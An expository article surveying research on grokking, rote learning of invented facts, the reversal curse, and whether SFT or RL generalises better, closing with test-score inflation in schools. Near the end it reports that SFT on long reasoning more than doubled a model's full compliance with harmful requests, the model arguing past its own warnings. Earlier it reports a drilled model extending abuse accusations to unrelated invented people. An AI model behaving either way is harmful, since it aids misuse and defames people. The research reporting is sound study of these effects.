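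Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, on addition modulo 113, which works like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours. Whenever a sum is 113 or more, you subtract 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The numbers from 0 to 112 make a table of 113 × 113 = 12,769 sums. They trained the network on 30% of these, about 3,830, and tested it on the rest. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4.

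Accuracy on the training sums soon reached 100%, while accuracy on the untrained sums stayed low for thousands of epochs, then climbed to nearly 100% after around 10,000. Anyone who had stopped training before that climb would have concluded that the network had only memorised the training sums.

The network had learned to add by rotation. It turned each number into an angle, combined the two angles, and compared the result with the angle for each possible answer. The score for an answer $c$ was roughly

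$$\text{score}(c) \approx \sum_{k} \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(a+b-c)\right)$$

where $k$ takes the five values 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A cosine is at its highest, 1, when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so all five terms equal 1 when $c$ is the correct answer. To get the angle for $a+b$ from the separate angles, the network used an identity from school trigonometry, $\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$, and its counterpart for sines.

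One value of $k$ would barely be enough to distinguish the correct answer from some wrong ones. With $k = 14$ alone, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, while the correct answer scores 1. With $k = 35$, the same wrong answer scores −0.99. If all five terms count equally, its total is about 1.4, compared with 5 for the correct answer.

To check this account, Nanda and colleagues removed parts of the network's output. Without the five key frequencies it did no better than chance. When they removed everything else and kept those five, it did slightly better than before. They then used the same method to follow the rule through training:

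| Epochs | What happens inside the network | Accuracy on untrained sums |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | It stores the training sums and makes no use of the rule | Low |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | The rule gradually forms and takes over from the stored answers | Still low |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | What remains of the stored answers disappears | Rises to nearly 100% |

The network had been gradually learning the rule for thousands of epochs before its accuracy on new sums suddenly jumped. Until then, the remains of the stored answers presumably outweighed the rule on those sums.

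### Why weight decay favours the rule

Once a network has memorised the training sums, its error on them is close to zero, so the data hardly change it any further. This network kept changing because of weight decay, a common technique that shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step. Parameters stay large only if training on the data keeps offsetting this shrinkage.

Under this pressure, training tends to favour whichever way of getting the same answers needs smaller parameters. Stored answers need separate adjustments for thousands of sums, while a handful of rotations can deal with all of them. Nanda and colleagues found that the rule needed smaller parameters overall. The sum of the squared parameters fell steadily as the rule formed and then sharply as the stored answers disappeared. Grokking took much longer with weaker weight decay, and it didn't happen without weight decay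 or another form of regularisation (techniques that discourage overly complex solutions).

Networks can learn modular multiplication as well as addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that a network trained on multiplication learns to turn it into addition, as people once did with tables of logarithms. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so multiplying 2 by 6 means adding the exponents to get 3⁵, which is 5. Ordinary multiplication gives 12, which also leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 7.

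### A race between memorising and finding the rule

Some networks skip the memorising stage. Nanda and colleagues noticed that when a network trained on enough of the table, its accuracy rose on trained and untrained sums together. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, explain this as a race between learning the rule and memorising the examples. They measured how long small transformers of many sizes took to learn modular division well enough to handle new cases, and how long they took to memorise an equal amount of random data, which had no rule to find.

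Small models learned the rule before they could have memorised the training data, so they generalised without delay. Larger models did both faster, but memorisation sped up more, so beyond a certain size models memorised first and generalised later (grokking). In Song and Ye's fitted formula, a model needs about 37 epochs to memorise data that take up 10% of its capacity, and about 1,000 epochs for data that take up 40%.

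Some of Song and Ye's models had more than enough capacity to store the whole training set and still learned the rule first, so running out of capacity can't be the only thing that makes a model generalise. Larger primes give longer tables, which take longer to memorise, and the formulas predicted that above a prime of about 168 no size of model would grok consistently. At 197 and 199, none of the sizes they tried showed delayed generalisation in all ten runs. However, the point where the two times cross only roughly indicated where grokking begins.

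### Does grokking happen in large language models?

A model that sees its training text about once has little chance to memorise it all and then keep training on it for thousands of epochs. In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) looked for a weaker form of delayed generalisation in ten pretraining snapshots of OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They counted a passage as memorised once the model's error on it fell and stayed low. Within mathematics, code and other areas, scores on related test questions often kept rising after the error on the matching training text had levelled off. The delay was longer for harder material, and they found no single moment when the model as a whole began to generalise.

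This may not be grokking. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a model can have a low error on a passage it has never seen by combining things it learned elsewhere, so its low error on the passages they call "memorised" may already reflect some generalisation. In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) object that Li's team fine-tuned each snapshot before testing it, which makes it hard to say how much of the improvement came from pretraining.

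Muckatira and colleagues ran a more controlled test on much smaller models, with 35 to 130 million parameters. The models had to prefer a grammatical sentence to a nearly identical ungrammatical one. The researchers separated sentences whose key phrase had appeared word for word in the training text from those whose key phrase had not. For five of the six points of grammar that met their criteria, the models reached 80% accuracy on the familiar phrases first and on the unfamiliar ones later. When the researchers split the sentences at random instead, gaps this large were rare.

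The delay is real, but it occurred within the first 2,000 steps of training and was much less dramatic than the one in the addition experiment. Phrases found in a sample of text are also likely to contain more common words, which may itself make them easier. So there is evidence that language models can handle familiar wording before they can apply the pattern more widely, but only weak evidence that large ones go through a long period of pure memorising and then grok.

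### Drilling invented facts with a meaningless token

A network can discover the rule for addition, but most facts do not follow from a rule. A model cannot work out who an invented person's mother is, so it has to memorise the answer. For facts like this, generalising means being able to use the answer when a question is worded differently.

Wu, Das and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, using facts learned in a way about as close to pure rote as possible. They used GPT-4 to invent 100 pairs of names for each of five relations, such as a person and their mother or a book and its author. They then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small pretrained language model, for 20 epochs on strings made of the first name, a made-up token and the second name. Every pair in a relation had the same token, but nothing in the strings showed what it meant. In the string "Gene Finley",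 token, "Cody Ross", for example, Cody could have been Gene's mother or employer.

After this drill, the researchers asked about the facts in ten ordinary wordings per relation, and the model's answers contained the right name 36% of the time. They then trained it for one epoch on 50 of the 100 facts in each relation, using one real question form, such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?" Accuracy on the ten other wordings rose to 76%. The model could also answer questions about facts that appeared only in the drill, and it answered questions in German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese although the second stage used only English.

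Longer drilling helped. The table shows results for the 100 author facts, always with the same short second stage:

| Epochs of drilling | Accuracy in the drill itself | Accuracy with new wordings after the second stage | Average probability given to the right answer with new wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 48% | 35% | 0.08 |
| 6 | 100% | 89% | 0.41 |
| 10 | 100% | 98% | 0.62 |
| 20 | 100% | 98% | 0.69 |

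The model could recite every fact after six epochs, but more repetition still made the facts easier to use later. After ten or more epochs of drilling, training on just one fact with one question form for eight epochs in the second stage was enough to reach about 75% accuracy.

This seems to happen because the drill stored 100 associations under one token, and the second stage gave that token a meaning. Wu and colleagues found that the model's representation of the token became more similar to its representations of real questions about the relation, but not to those of unrelated questions. When they had the model memorise pairs without the token, it couldn't generalise. The token could also take on a harmful meaning. After the model had learned pairs of mothers and children, training on 50 statements that one person was abusing the other led it to say the same about the remaining pairs.

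The finding held for eight models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, but the accuracy figures are a little generous because an answer counted as correct if the right name appeared anywhere in 50 tokens of output. Across all five relations, the average probability of the right answer with new wordings rose only from about 0 to 0.17 after the second stage. It was 0.79 when the question had the form used in training.

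### Facts that a model can recite but not retrieve

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, got almost the opposite result. They invented 100,000 people and wrote a six-sentence biography of each, covering their date and place of birth, university, subject, employer and place of work. Because the people were invented, the questions couldn't have appeared in other training data, as happens with many public benchmarks. They trained models from scratch on the biographies, then fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half the people and tested them on the other half.

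The models could reproduce the biographies word for word but mostly failed to answer the questions. A follow-up in the same series, *Physics of Language Models* (2023), reports an average accuracy of 9.7% when the training data had one biography of each person, and 96.6% when it had five with different wording and sentence order. A larger model or longer training did not make up for the lack of variety.

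Allen-Zhu and Li examined the models' internal representations to find out why. Suppose the only text about Anya always gives her birthday, then her birthplace, then her university. When the model predicts the university, it can associate it with the combination of earlier details instead of with her name. The model then fails to answer a question that mentions only her name. If the sentences come in a different order each time, only the name always appears before the university. Allen-Zhu and Li could read a person's details almost directly from the representation of the name in models trained on varied biographies, but mostly could not in the others.

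This may also explain why Wu's drill worked. In the drill, each answer came straight after a name and the token, so the model couldn't tie it to a longer passage. But the experiments also differ in other ways, including the number of facts and whether the model had already learned ordinary language, so comparing them doesn't show which difference mattered.

### The reversal curse

Varied wording doesn't help a model recall a fact in reverse if every version states it in the same direction. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, with 30 paraphrases of each. When the training statements put the description first, as in "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne", the model gave the right name from the description 96.7% of the time. When they put the name first, it did so almost 0% of the time, and the right name was no more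 likely than a random one.

GPT-4 had a similar problem with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. Models can easily reverse a fact that appears in the prompt, so the problem is with what they store during training.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) gives the usual explanation for the reversal curse. A language model learns only to predict what comes next, so the sentence "A is B" trains it to produce B after A but not A after B. People have a milder form of this difficulty when a test reverses the questions they practised.

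The curse still affects models trained in the ordinary way, but researchers have found several ways round it:

- **Reversed text.** Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on each text twice, once forwards and once with the word order reversed but names kept intact. This greatly improved performance on reversal tasks.
- **Hidden words.** Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found that Gemma-3 4B still scored close to 0% after ordinary training. When the training examples sometimes hid a name and the model had to fill it in, it reached 45% on facts about invented celebrities.
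- **Statements of identity.** Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, added sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice". These contain no reversed facts, but they raised a model with a billion parameters from near zero to 50% on reversal questions.

A model that learns to recall a fact in both directions may still not store it as a single idea. Coda-Forno and colleagues compared the internal representations of facts and found that a fact and its reverse were far apart. In Gemma, they were no easier to match than unrelated facts. The model seemed to have stored two separate entries. If training never required the model to produce the first name from the second, accuracy fell back to zero.

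Wu and colleagues had some success with drilling here too. After the model had memorised who was whose mother, they trained it on some of these facts in reverse. Its accuracy on the remaining facts in reverse rose from 0 to 26%, compared with 1% for ordinary fine-tuning.

All of these experiments train models on new facts stated mainly in one order, so they don't show how often today's largest models fail on well-known facts, which usually appear in both orders in the training text. Golovneva and colleagues point out that the problem is likely to persist for rare facts even with trillions of tokens, because such a fact may appear in only one order.

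### Which conditions make the difference?

Wu's models had already learned what a mother was and how to answer a question, so the second stage only had to connect the drilled facts to that knowledge. Ma and colleagues' mathematical proof that statements of identity can work also assumes a model that already represents "husband" and "wife" as opposites. But a general knowledge of language isn't always enough. Allen-Zhu and Li report that other researchers found Llama-7B had the same difficulty retrieving facts, even though it had already had ordinary pretraining.

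Practice at retrieving similar facts seems to help more. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half of the people into the original training, accuracy on questions about the other half reached 86.6%, even with a single biography of each person. They compare this to studying to pass the test, because the model first learned the answers to the questions and only then learned to extract the same kind of information from the biographies. Giving only some of the people varied biographies, as celebrities have on the web, also made it easier for the model to retrieve facts about the rest.

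Varying the wording of training data helps a model generalise when it removes misleading clues, as changing the order of sentences in the biographies did. The variation has to come while the model is storing the facts, since later fine-tuning did little to make facts stored in a single form easier to recall. It also has to be the right kind of variation, since thirty paraphrases of a fact in one direction did not help Berglund's models recall it in the other.

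**Regularisation** was essential in the addition experiment but much less important for images. Without weight decay or artificially varied copies of the pictures, Zhang and colleagues' network scored about 86% on new images, and with both it scored 89%. A race between memorising and learning the shared pattern could explain the difference. A network that learns the pattern early can generalise with little regularisation, but one that memorises first has no training errors left to correct, so something else, such as weight decay, has to push it towards the rule.

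**Training time.** Training a model further after it has fitted its data can greatly improve generalisation, as in grokking and in Wu's drill. Wu and colleagues also tested whether a model could combine two facts, such as who someone's mother is and where she studied. Accuracy stayed at 14% for up to 15 epochs of drilling on the first fact and rose to 36% after 20. However, a multiple-choice version of the test showed no such jump, and the model scored 95% when both facts were in the prompt, which weakens the evidence that longer drilling helps a model combine facts.

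Training a model for longer does little to teach it a skill that the training never requires. A model can go over "A is B" for many more epochs without ever having to produce A from B. Repeated passes over worked solutions to reasoning problems are different, because the model could learn a method as well as the answers.

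## Does copying worked solutions generalise worse than being rewarded for right answers?

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, trained copies of one model by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and by reinforcement learning (RL), then changed the rules of the task. Their title became a popular summary of how the two methods differ, but later experiments suggest that it is too simple, because SFT can generalise well if the solutions include reasoning, the instructions vary and training lasts long enough.

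### A card game and a walk through New York

Chu and colleagues used Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, an open model with 11 billion parameters that accepts text and images. In their card game, the model saw four playing cards and had to make 24 using each number exactly once. During training, the prompt said that jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10. In the test, they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and every hand included at least one of these cards. The test prompt stated the new rule.

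Under the training rule, a queen counts as 10, so the hand Q, 6, 4, 4 can be solved with 10 + 6 + 4 + 4 = 24. Under the new rule, a queen counts as 12, so the same sum comes to 26, but 12 × 4 − 6 × 4 = 24 works. A model that has learned to treat every queen as 10 will give the old sum, however good its arithmetic is.

In the navigation task, the model followed written directions through city streets and chose an action at each step. It trained on routes in New York with compass directions such as "north" and "southwest". In the test it had to use "left", "right", "slightly left" or "slightly right", so the correct word depended on which way it was facing. Both tasks had a text version and a version with pictures.

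The researchers first used SFT to teach the model the required answer format. They then continued SFT on one copy and used RL on another, with about the same amount of computation for each. The SFT examples for the card game gave the card values and a correct formula, but no reasoning about how to find it. In RL, the model had up to five tries at each hand, with feedback from a checking program on whether each try was right.

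| Test with changed rules | Before further training | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game, pictures | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, photographs | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The navigation figures are the share of single steps that the model got right. The largest change in the table is the drop in accuracy after SFT. Before SFT, the model could already use "left" and "right" on most steps of the text version, but afterwards it hardly ever did. Chu and colleagues give an example where the prompt allowed only left and right turns and the model answered "northwest". They found that such errors became more common with more SFT.

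The gains from RL were much smaller. After RL the model still failed on 85% of the hands in the text version of the card game, so "generalizes" overstates that result. In the navigation task, the reward depended on whether each action matched an expert's route, so the target was fixed at each step, although the model had to produce the action itself before it was marked.

RL helped more when the rules stayed the same and only the pictures changed. Training on black cards with RL raised the model's score on red cards from 23.6% to 41.2%, while SFT lowered it to 13.7%. On a test of only 18 routes in cities around the world, RL raised the score from 16.7% (3 routes) to 77.8% (14 routes), while SFT lowered it to 11.1% (2 routes).

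RL also depended on SFT. When Chu and colleagues skipped the initial SFT, the model rambled, and in one case it tried to write a Python program to solve the hand and ran out of space. RL didn't improve the model because it produced no usable answers to reward. RL also failed to fix a model that had been given far too much SFT.

Chu and colleagues tried SFT on examples that included mistakes and the checker's comments on them, and the model still did badly under the new rule. They concluded that SFT itself, not the data, caused the memorisation. Later researchers have mostly disputed this, because there were many other ways to change the data.

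### Instructions that never change

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, repeated the card game with two other models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B. They also added Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The models trained with moves named "up", "down", "left" and "right", and the test renamed them, for example as the numbers 1 to 4. After SFT on answers alone, both models scored zero on this test.

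To find out why, the researchers gave the new names in the prompt but had the program accept only the old ones. The SFT models now solved 93% and 90% of the puzzles, so they had kept the skill but were ignoring the instructions. Llama did the same in the card game. It scored 0% when face cards counted as 5 or 7, but 68% when the prompt gave a new value and the program still scored by the old one. Qwen was an exception, with only 1% on that test.

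This behaviour makes sense given the training data. Every example had the same instructions, so the model could reduce its loss without using them. The biographies that always listed a person's details in one order had a similar flaw, because they let the model rely on a clue that would be missing later.

Lin and colleagues' remedy was to vary the instructions. In Sokoban they picked four random words as the names of the moves for each example, and Qwen's success with unfamiliar names rose from zero to between 84% and 92%. In the card game they varied the value of the face cards. They also tried solutions that included a chain of thought. The results for Llama show that the two changes solve different problems:

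| Training | Face cards count as 7 | Face cards count as 11, 12 and 13 | Five cards instead of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| SFT on answers, with varied rules | 72% | 6% | 0% |
| SFT on solutions with reasoning | 93% | 86% | 18% |
| SFT on solutions with reasoning, with varied rules | 93% | 89% | 23% |
| RL after brief SFT | 83% | 76% | 37% |

The middle column is the test that Chu and colleagues used, and varied rules alone hardly helped there. In that test, the model has to both accept that a queen is no longer 10 and calculate with numbers above 10, which it never saw in training. Varied rules taught Llama to read the prompt, but to handle the larger numbers it needed practice in working towards a formula as well as examples of finished formulas.

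These results refute the claim that SFT can only memorise, but RL helped produce them. The solutions with reasoning came from another model, Qwen3-8B, which Lin and colleagues had first trained with RL on the same tasks. They kept only its correct solutions. So the experiment shows that copying can pass on a skill that generalises, but leaves open whether anyone could have produced such good examples without RL. The RL results in Sokoban are also a weak baseline, since Llama solved only 43% of the ordinary puzzles after RL. For every method, the researchers reported scores from the point in training with the best average test results, which somewhat inflates all the scores.

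### Stopping too early

How long SFT lasts can also change the conclusion. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained pretrained models on 20,480 mathematics problems with long chains of thought. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, had written the solutions, and the researchers kept only those with correct answers. They then followed the models' scores in other subjects during eight passes through the data. The table gives averages over three training runs of Qwen3-14B:

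| Point in training | Competition mathematics | Programming | Graduate-level science | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 14.7% | 37.5% | 41.8% | 64.2% |
| A quarter of the first pass | 24.3% | 15.5% | 29.3% | 35.6% |
| End of the first pass | 48.3% | 42.0% | 46.1% | 58.2% |
| End of the eighth pass | 66.0% | 54.5% | 63.4% | 68.4% |

After one pass through the training data, the model was much better at mathematics and slightly better at programming and science, but worse at following instructions. That looks like narrow learning, and earlier researchers who trained for a short time had reported the same pattern. After eight passes, the model was better than at the start on all four tests.

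The model seems to have picked up the length and phrasing of the solutions it was trained on well before it could use the methods in them. On the science questions, its average answer grew from about 1,000 tokens to 23,000 when scores were lowest, then shrank to 9,000 as they recovered. Ren and colleagues compare two attempts at the same geometry problem. Early in training, the model derived an equation it couldn't solve, wrote repeatedly that it was stuck, and reached the length limit without an answer. At the end of training, it made an arithmetic mistake, solved the problem a second way, got a different result, and then corrected the faulty step.

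For the same amount of training, repeating examples helped more than adding new ones. The researchers compared eight passes over about 2,500 examples with a single pass over about 20,000. The model scored 62% in competition mathematics and 60% in science after the eight passes, compared with 48% and 47% after the single pass. Eight passes over the larger set produced even higher scores, but took eight times as much training.

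This has a limit. When Ren and colleagues made 16 passes with large adjustments that never tapered off, scores eventually fell in most subjects, including mathematics, but the same number of passes with the usual tapering didn't cause this decline.

### What the solutions contain

Ren and colleagues also trained models on Countdown, a game much like the card game. The player combines a few given numbers to reach a target, for instance 5 × 6 + 4 = 34. The solutions again came from Qwen3-32B, which tries a combination, abandons it, tries another and checks the result. The only mathematics in these solutions is simple arithmetic.

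After training on about 20,000 of these Countdown games, Qwen3-14B's score rose from 15% to 42% in competition mathematics, from 38% to 44% in programming and from 42% to 53% in science. Training the model instead on real mathematics problems, with the exploratory reasoning cut out to leave a clear step-by-step solution, raised its competition mathematics score only to 17%. So for hard problems, examples of how a search proceeds helped more than neat solutions to relevant mathematics. The neat solutions were better for following instructions, which training on Countdown made slightly worse.

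The quality of the solutions also mattered. Human-written solutions from a widely used collection were often short and sometimes skipped steps, and training on them reduced the programming score from 38% to 20%. Researchers who used such data could easily have blamed SFT for the drop.

Weaker models got much less from the same solutions. Qwen3-1.7B, with about an eighth as many parameters, fell from 59% to 56% on a standard mathematics test, while its average answer grew from 1,700 tokens to 16,800. On one problem it found the right candidates early, then wrote dozens of times that it should check 17, 53 and 71, until it ran out of space. Ren and colleagues conclude that weak models copy the wordiness of the reasoning without its substance. That conclusion is a little too strong, because the same model's score rose from 22% to 34% on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

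In 11 training solutions, the words that the 14-billion-parameter model predicted much better than the small model included many like "therefore", "alternatively" and "wait", which mark a conclusion or a change of direction. The small model could follow the calculations fairly well but was worse at predicting when to reconsider.

Model size isn't the only factor in how well training on worked solutions generalises. InternLM2.5-20B has more parameters than Qwen3-14B but started out worse at mathematics, and training on the Countdown solutions raised its score on the standard mathematics test only from 53.7% to 54.5%.

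### Mathematics lessons and harmful requests

Some of the skills that carried over were unwanted. Ren and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B 300 harmful requests and had GPT-4.1 judge the answers. The model complied fully with 20% of the requests before training, 23% after SFT on the neat mathematics solutions, and 54% after SFT on the same problems with long reasoning.

In many of these answers, the model began with a warning, reasoned that the information could serve an educational purpose, and then supplied it. A program that searched for phrases like these found several of them in 67% of answers after training on long reasoning, up from 6% before. The researchers suggest that the model had practised getting round obstacles and now treated its own refusal as another one. If they are right, this is far transfer from mathematics problems to requests about weapons and fraud. But the evidence for that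 mechanism is only correlational. The starting models had also not been trained as assistants, so the effect on a finished product could be smaller or larger.

### Giving SFT as many attempts as RL

In RL the model usually makes several attempts at each question, while in SFT it sees a single solution. Comparisons of the two often overlook this difference and assume that using the same questions makes them fair. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) corrected for the difference in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,000 mathematics questions and tested it on 12 sets of questions outside mathematics, such as planning, science and Chinese-language exams.

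The solutions for SFT came from two sources, a larger model (Qwen3-14B) and the version of Qwen2.5-7B already trained with RL. The first experiments used one correct solution per question. Sampling eight attempts per question, as in RL, then gave about 40,000 correct solutions and 99,000 wrong ones.

| Training | Examples | Average score outside mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 33.8 |
| SFT, one correct solution per question, from the larger model | 15,607 | 34.9 |
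| SFT, one correct solution per question, from the RL-trained model | 14,512 | 38.7 |
| SFT, matched attempts, from the larger model | about 138,000 | 36.7 |
| SFT, matched attempts, from the RL-trained model | about 138,000 | 43.7 |
| SFT, matched attempts, 90% from the RL-trained model and 10% from the larger one | about 138,000 | 44.4 |
| RL | 8 attempts per question | 43.8 |

SFT did as well as RL when given as many attempts. The best mixture led by 0.6, but each score has a standard error of about 0.4 and the researchers trained each model only once, so this is best treated as a tie. With Qwen3-8B-Base, a mixture with half its data from each source also tied, 42.6 against 42.5.

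Training on only the correct solutions brought SFT close to RL, and adding the wrong ones closed the rest of the gap. Hou and colleagues suggest that the wrong solutions helped because they often contain many correct steps. RL would have penalised the steps in those attempts, including the correct ones.

The average score only partly reflects reasoning. Most of the gap between RL and SFT on single solutions from the larger model comes from two related multiple-choice tests, on which the SFT model scored about 1%. Questions on one of them have ten options, so guessing would score about 10%. The SFT model probably failed to finish its answers or to state them in a form that the scoring program could read. Answering properly in an unfamiliar format is a useful kind of generalisation, but it is different from reasoning better about science or planning.

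Hou and colleagues also found that training on fewer distinct solutions, repeated to keep the amount of training the same, led to worse results. This need not contradict Ren and colleagues' finding about repetition, because the two teams made different comparisons. Hou's team kept all the questions and reduced the number of different solutions to each, while Ren's team compared a few questions seen many times with many questions seen once. Both results would make sense if a model gains from returning to a question several times, preferably with a new solution each time, though neither team tested that idea directly.

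### Which explanation fits the results?

**Reasoning in the solutions** is the best-supported factor. Chu and colleagues' examples had none, and including it in Lin's card game raised Llama's score on their test from 0% to 86%. Ren's comparison is cleaner because the questions and final solutions were the same with and without the exploratory reasoning. Qwen3-14B scored 49 percentage points higher with the reasoning than without it in competition mathematics, and about 15 points higher in both programming and science. The smaller Qwen3-8B gained in mathematics but not in programming. Worked examples also help human beginners, although a teacher would usually leave out the false starts that seem to have been useful here.

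Varied instructions clearly stop a model from ignoring the prompt, but the evidence that varied methods of solution help is weaker. Hou's team used a model to label the methods in its training solutions and counted 138, including parity arguments and the pigeonhole principle. Larger datasets contained more of the rare methods. On a broad test, a model trained without solutions with rare methods used those methods 40 times in correct answers, compared with 108 times when training included those solutions. The team did not report how much leaving them out changed the model's overall score.

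Hou and colleagues also proved a result about a very simple network trained on questions that each have $K$ valid methods. If SFT shows one method much more often than the rest, the network generalises to test questions that need a method used in at least $1/\log K$ of the training solutions. It gets at most half of the questions right when they need methods with a share of $1/K$ or less. RL rewards any correct answer equally, and in this setting the network learns all $K$ methods equally well. The proof assumes that the network already connects each clue in a question with the right answer, so training only has to teach it which clues to use. It doesn't cover how a model could find a method it doesn't have.

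**Closeness to the model's own output** made a large difference in Hou's experiment. With matched attempts, training on solutions from the RL-trained version of the same model led to a score of 43.7, compared with 36.7 for solutions from the larger model. A plausible reason is that another model's solutions contain many tokens to which the model in training assigns low probability. These tokens add most to the SFT loss, even though some are only matters of style.

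But Ren's models learned very well from solutions by Qwen3-32B and by DeepSeek-R1, which comes from a different developer. The length of training may explain the difference. Hou's team made a single pass with small adjustments. When Ren's team did that, their model's score for following instructions fell from 64% to 41%. Unfamiliar solutions may take longer to learn from without being worse in the end. Running Hou's experiment with eight passes would help to settle this.

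*RL's Razor* (2025), by Idan Shenfeld, Jyothish Pari and Pulkit Agrawal, proposes that RL's advantage comes from **a smaller departure from the starting model**. As Lin and colleagues summarise it, SFT makes a model forget more of what it could do before, and the more the model's output probabilities move, the more it forgets. RL moves them less because it works with the model's own attempts. This fits Chu's navigation results, where SFT wiped out an ability the model already had.

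Lin and colleagues tested a related idea by penalising SFT for moving the parameters away from their starting values. With the strongest penalty, Llama's success with renamed Sokoban moves rose from zero to between 48% and 67%, but its success with the ordinary moves fell from 92% to 77%. In the card game, the same kind of penalty never raised Llama's success above 25% when face cards counted as 5 or 7, and it made Llama much worse under the training rule. Varied instructions did better on both counts. Staying close to the starting model seems to protect old abilities, but it can stop the model from learning the new task.

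The experiments favour explaining SFT's weaker generalisation by its training data rather than by a fixed limit of the method. They don't make RL unnecessary, because the best SFT data in Lin's and Hou's experiments came mainly or entirely from models that RL had already trained, as did the DeepSeek-R1 solutions. Copying may be a good way to teach other models a skill that one model already has, while RL can improve a model without supplied solutions.

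Ren and colleagues compared the two methods directly by training Qwen3-14B on the same questions for the same number of updates. It reached 66% in competition mathematics with SFT and at most 20% with RL. However, the SFT model learned from a larger, stronger model's solutions, while the RL model had only its own attempts. The researchers also did not match total computation, and they warn against treating the result as a general ranking.

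### Would larger models behave in the same way?

All of these models are small by current standards. Chu's had 11 billion parameters, those Lin and Hou trained had 7 or 8 billion, and Ren's largest, Gemma3-27B, had 27 billion. Gemma3-27B also improved in other subjects after eight passes over the mathematics problems, though less steadily than Qwen3-14B.

Within the Qwen3 family, larger models generalised better from the same solutions. If that trend continues, SFT on good reasoning should work at least as well for the much larger models that leading developers train. But the trend is based on four models, the largest with 14 billion parameters, and InternLM shows that parameter counts can be misleading.

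The failure to read instructions probably matters less for general-purpose assistants, because developers train them on many kinds of prompts. The danger is more realistic when a company fine-tunes a model for one job with one template. A model that has sorted thousands of customer complaints into the same five categories might keep using them after someone changes the list in the prompt. Testing the model with the old list would not reveal the problem.

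It is harder to say how much depends on pretraining. Most of the evidence that SFT can match RL comes from Qwen models, and Lin and colleagues note that the pretraining data for Qwen3-8B contained a lot of reasoning and science. Training on about 20,000 solutions to a number game may improve such a model's science answers because it has already seen a lot of science and careful reasoning, and the training teaches it to combine the two. A model without that background might learn only to play the game.

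## Does rewarding only the final answer teach sound reasoning?

RLVR usually rewards a right answer whether or not the reasoning behind it is sound. School systems do something similar when they attach rewards and penalties to scores on tests with fixed answers. Those scores often go up, but that may mean that pupils have learned the test better than the subject.

### Rising scores on one test

In the 1990s, Texas pupils had to pass a mostly multiple-choice state test to graduate from high school, and officials also used the scores in judging teachers and principals. In *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000) compared the results with those on the National Assessment of Educational Progress, which carried no consequences. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-graders' reading scores rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations on the state test, depending on the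 ethnic group, but by only about 0.13 to 0.15 on the national one. Reading scores on the national test rose about as much in the rest of the country. Texas made larger gains than other states in fourth-grade mathematics, although scores on the state test again exaggerated them.

Klein and colleagues did not establish the cause, but one explanation they considered plausible was that many schools spent a lot of class time preparing for the state test, whose questions looked much the same from year to year. Lower effort on a test that doesn't count can't easily explain slower growth, because it should lower pupils' scores every year. Earlier in 2000, another RAND team had praised Texas's national results. The two reports can both be right, since pupils can do fairly well on a national test while gains on their own state's test are inflated, although Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* treats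 the reports as being in direct conflict.

Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, came closer to isolating the cause. They studied a large, poor urban district that switched to a new test after 1986. Scores are in school years, so 4.3 is the level of a typical pupil three months into fourth grade. In third-grade mathematics, the median school scored 4.25 on the old test in 1986, dropped to 3.7 on the new test a year later, and climbed to 4.3 by 1990. When the researchers gave the old test again in 1990, the median was only 3.8.

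They also gave some pupils another version of the new test, and those pupils did as well on it as on the official one. So the pupils had not simply memorised the answers to particular questions, and they made an effort even on a test that didn't count. But their skill carried over much less to other ways of testing the same mathematics. On a test with similar content that included open-ended questions, pupils scored 15 percentile points lower, even after the researchers adjusted for its difficulty. The results for reading were less consistent.

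The psychologist Donald Campbell described the general problem in the 1970s. Campbell's law holds that the more people use a number to make social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more the number distorts what it was meant to measure. A school district in Texarkana paid contractors according to how much pupils' scores rose, and the contractors taught pupils the answers to questions on the final test. Campbell thought the same tests could be good indicators when teachers were aiming at general competence.

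### How the reward reaches each step

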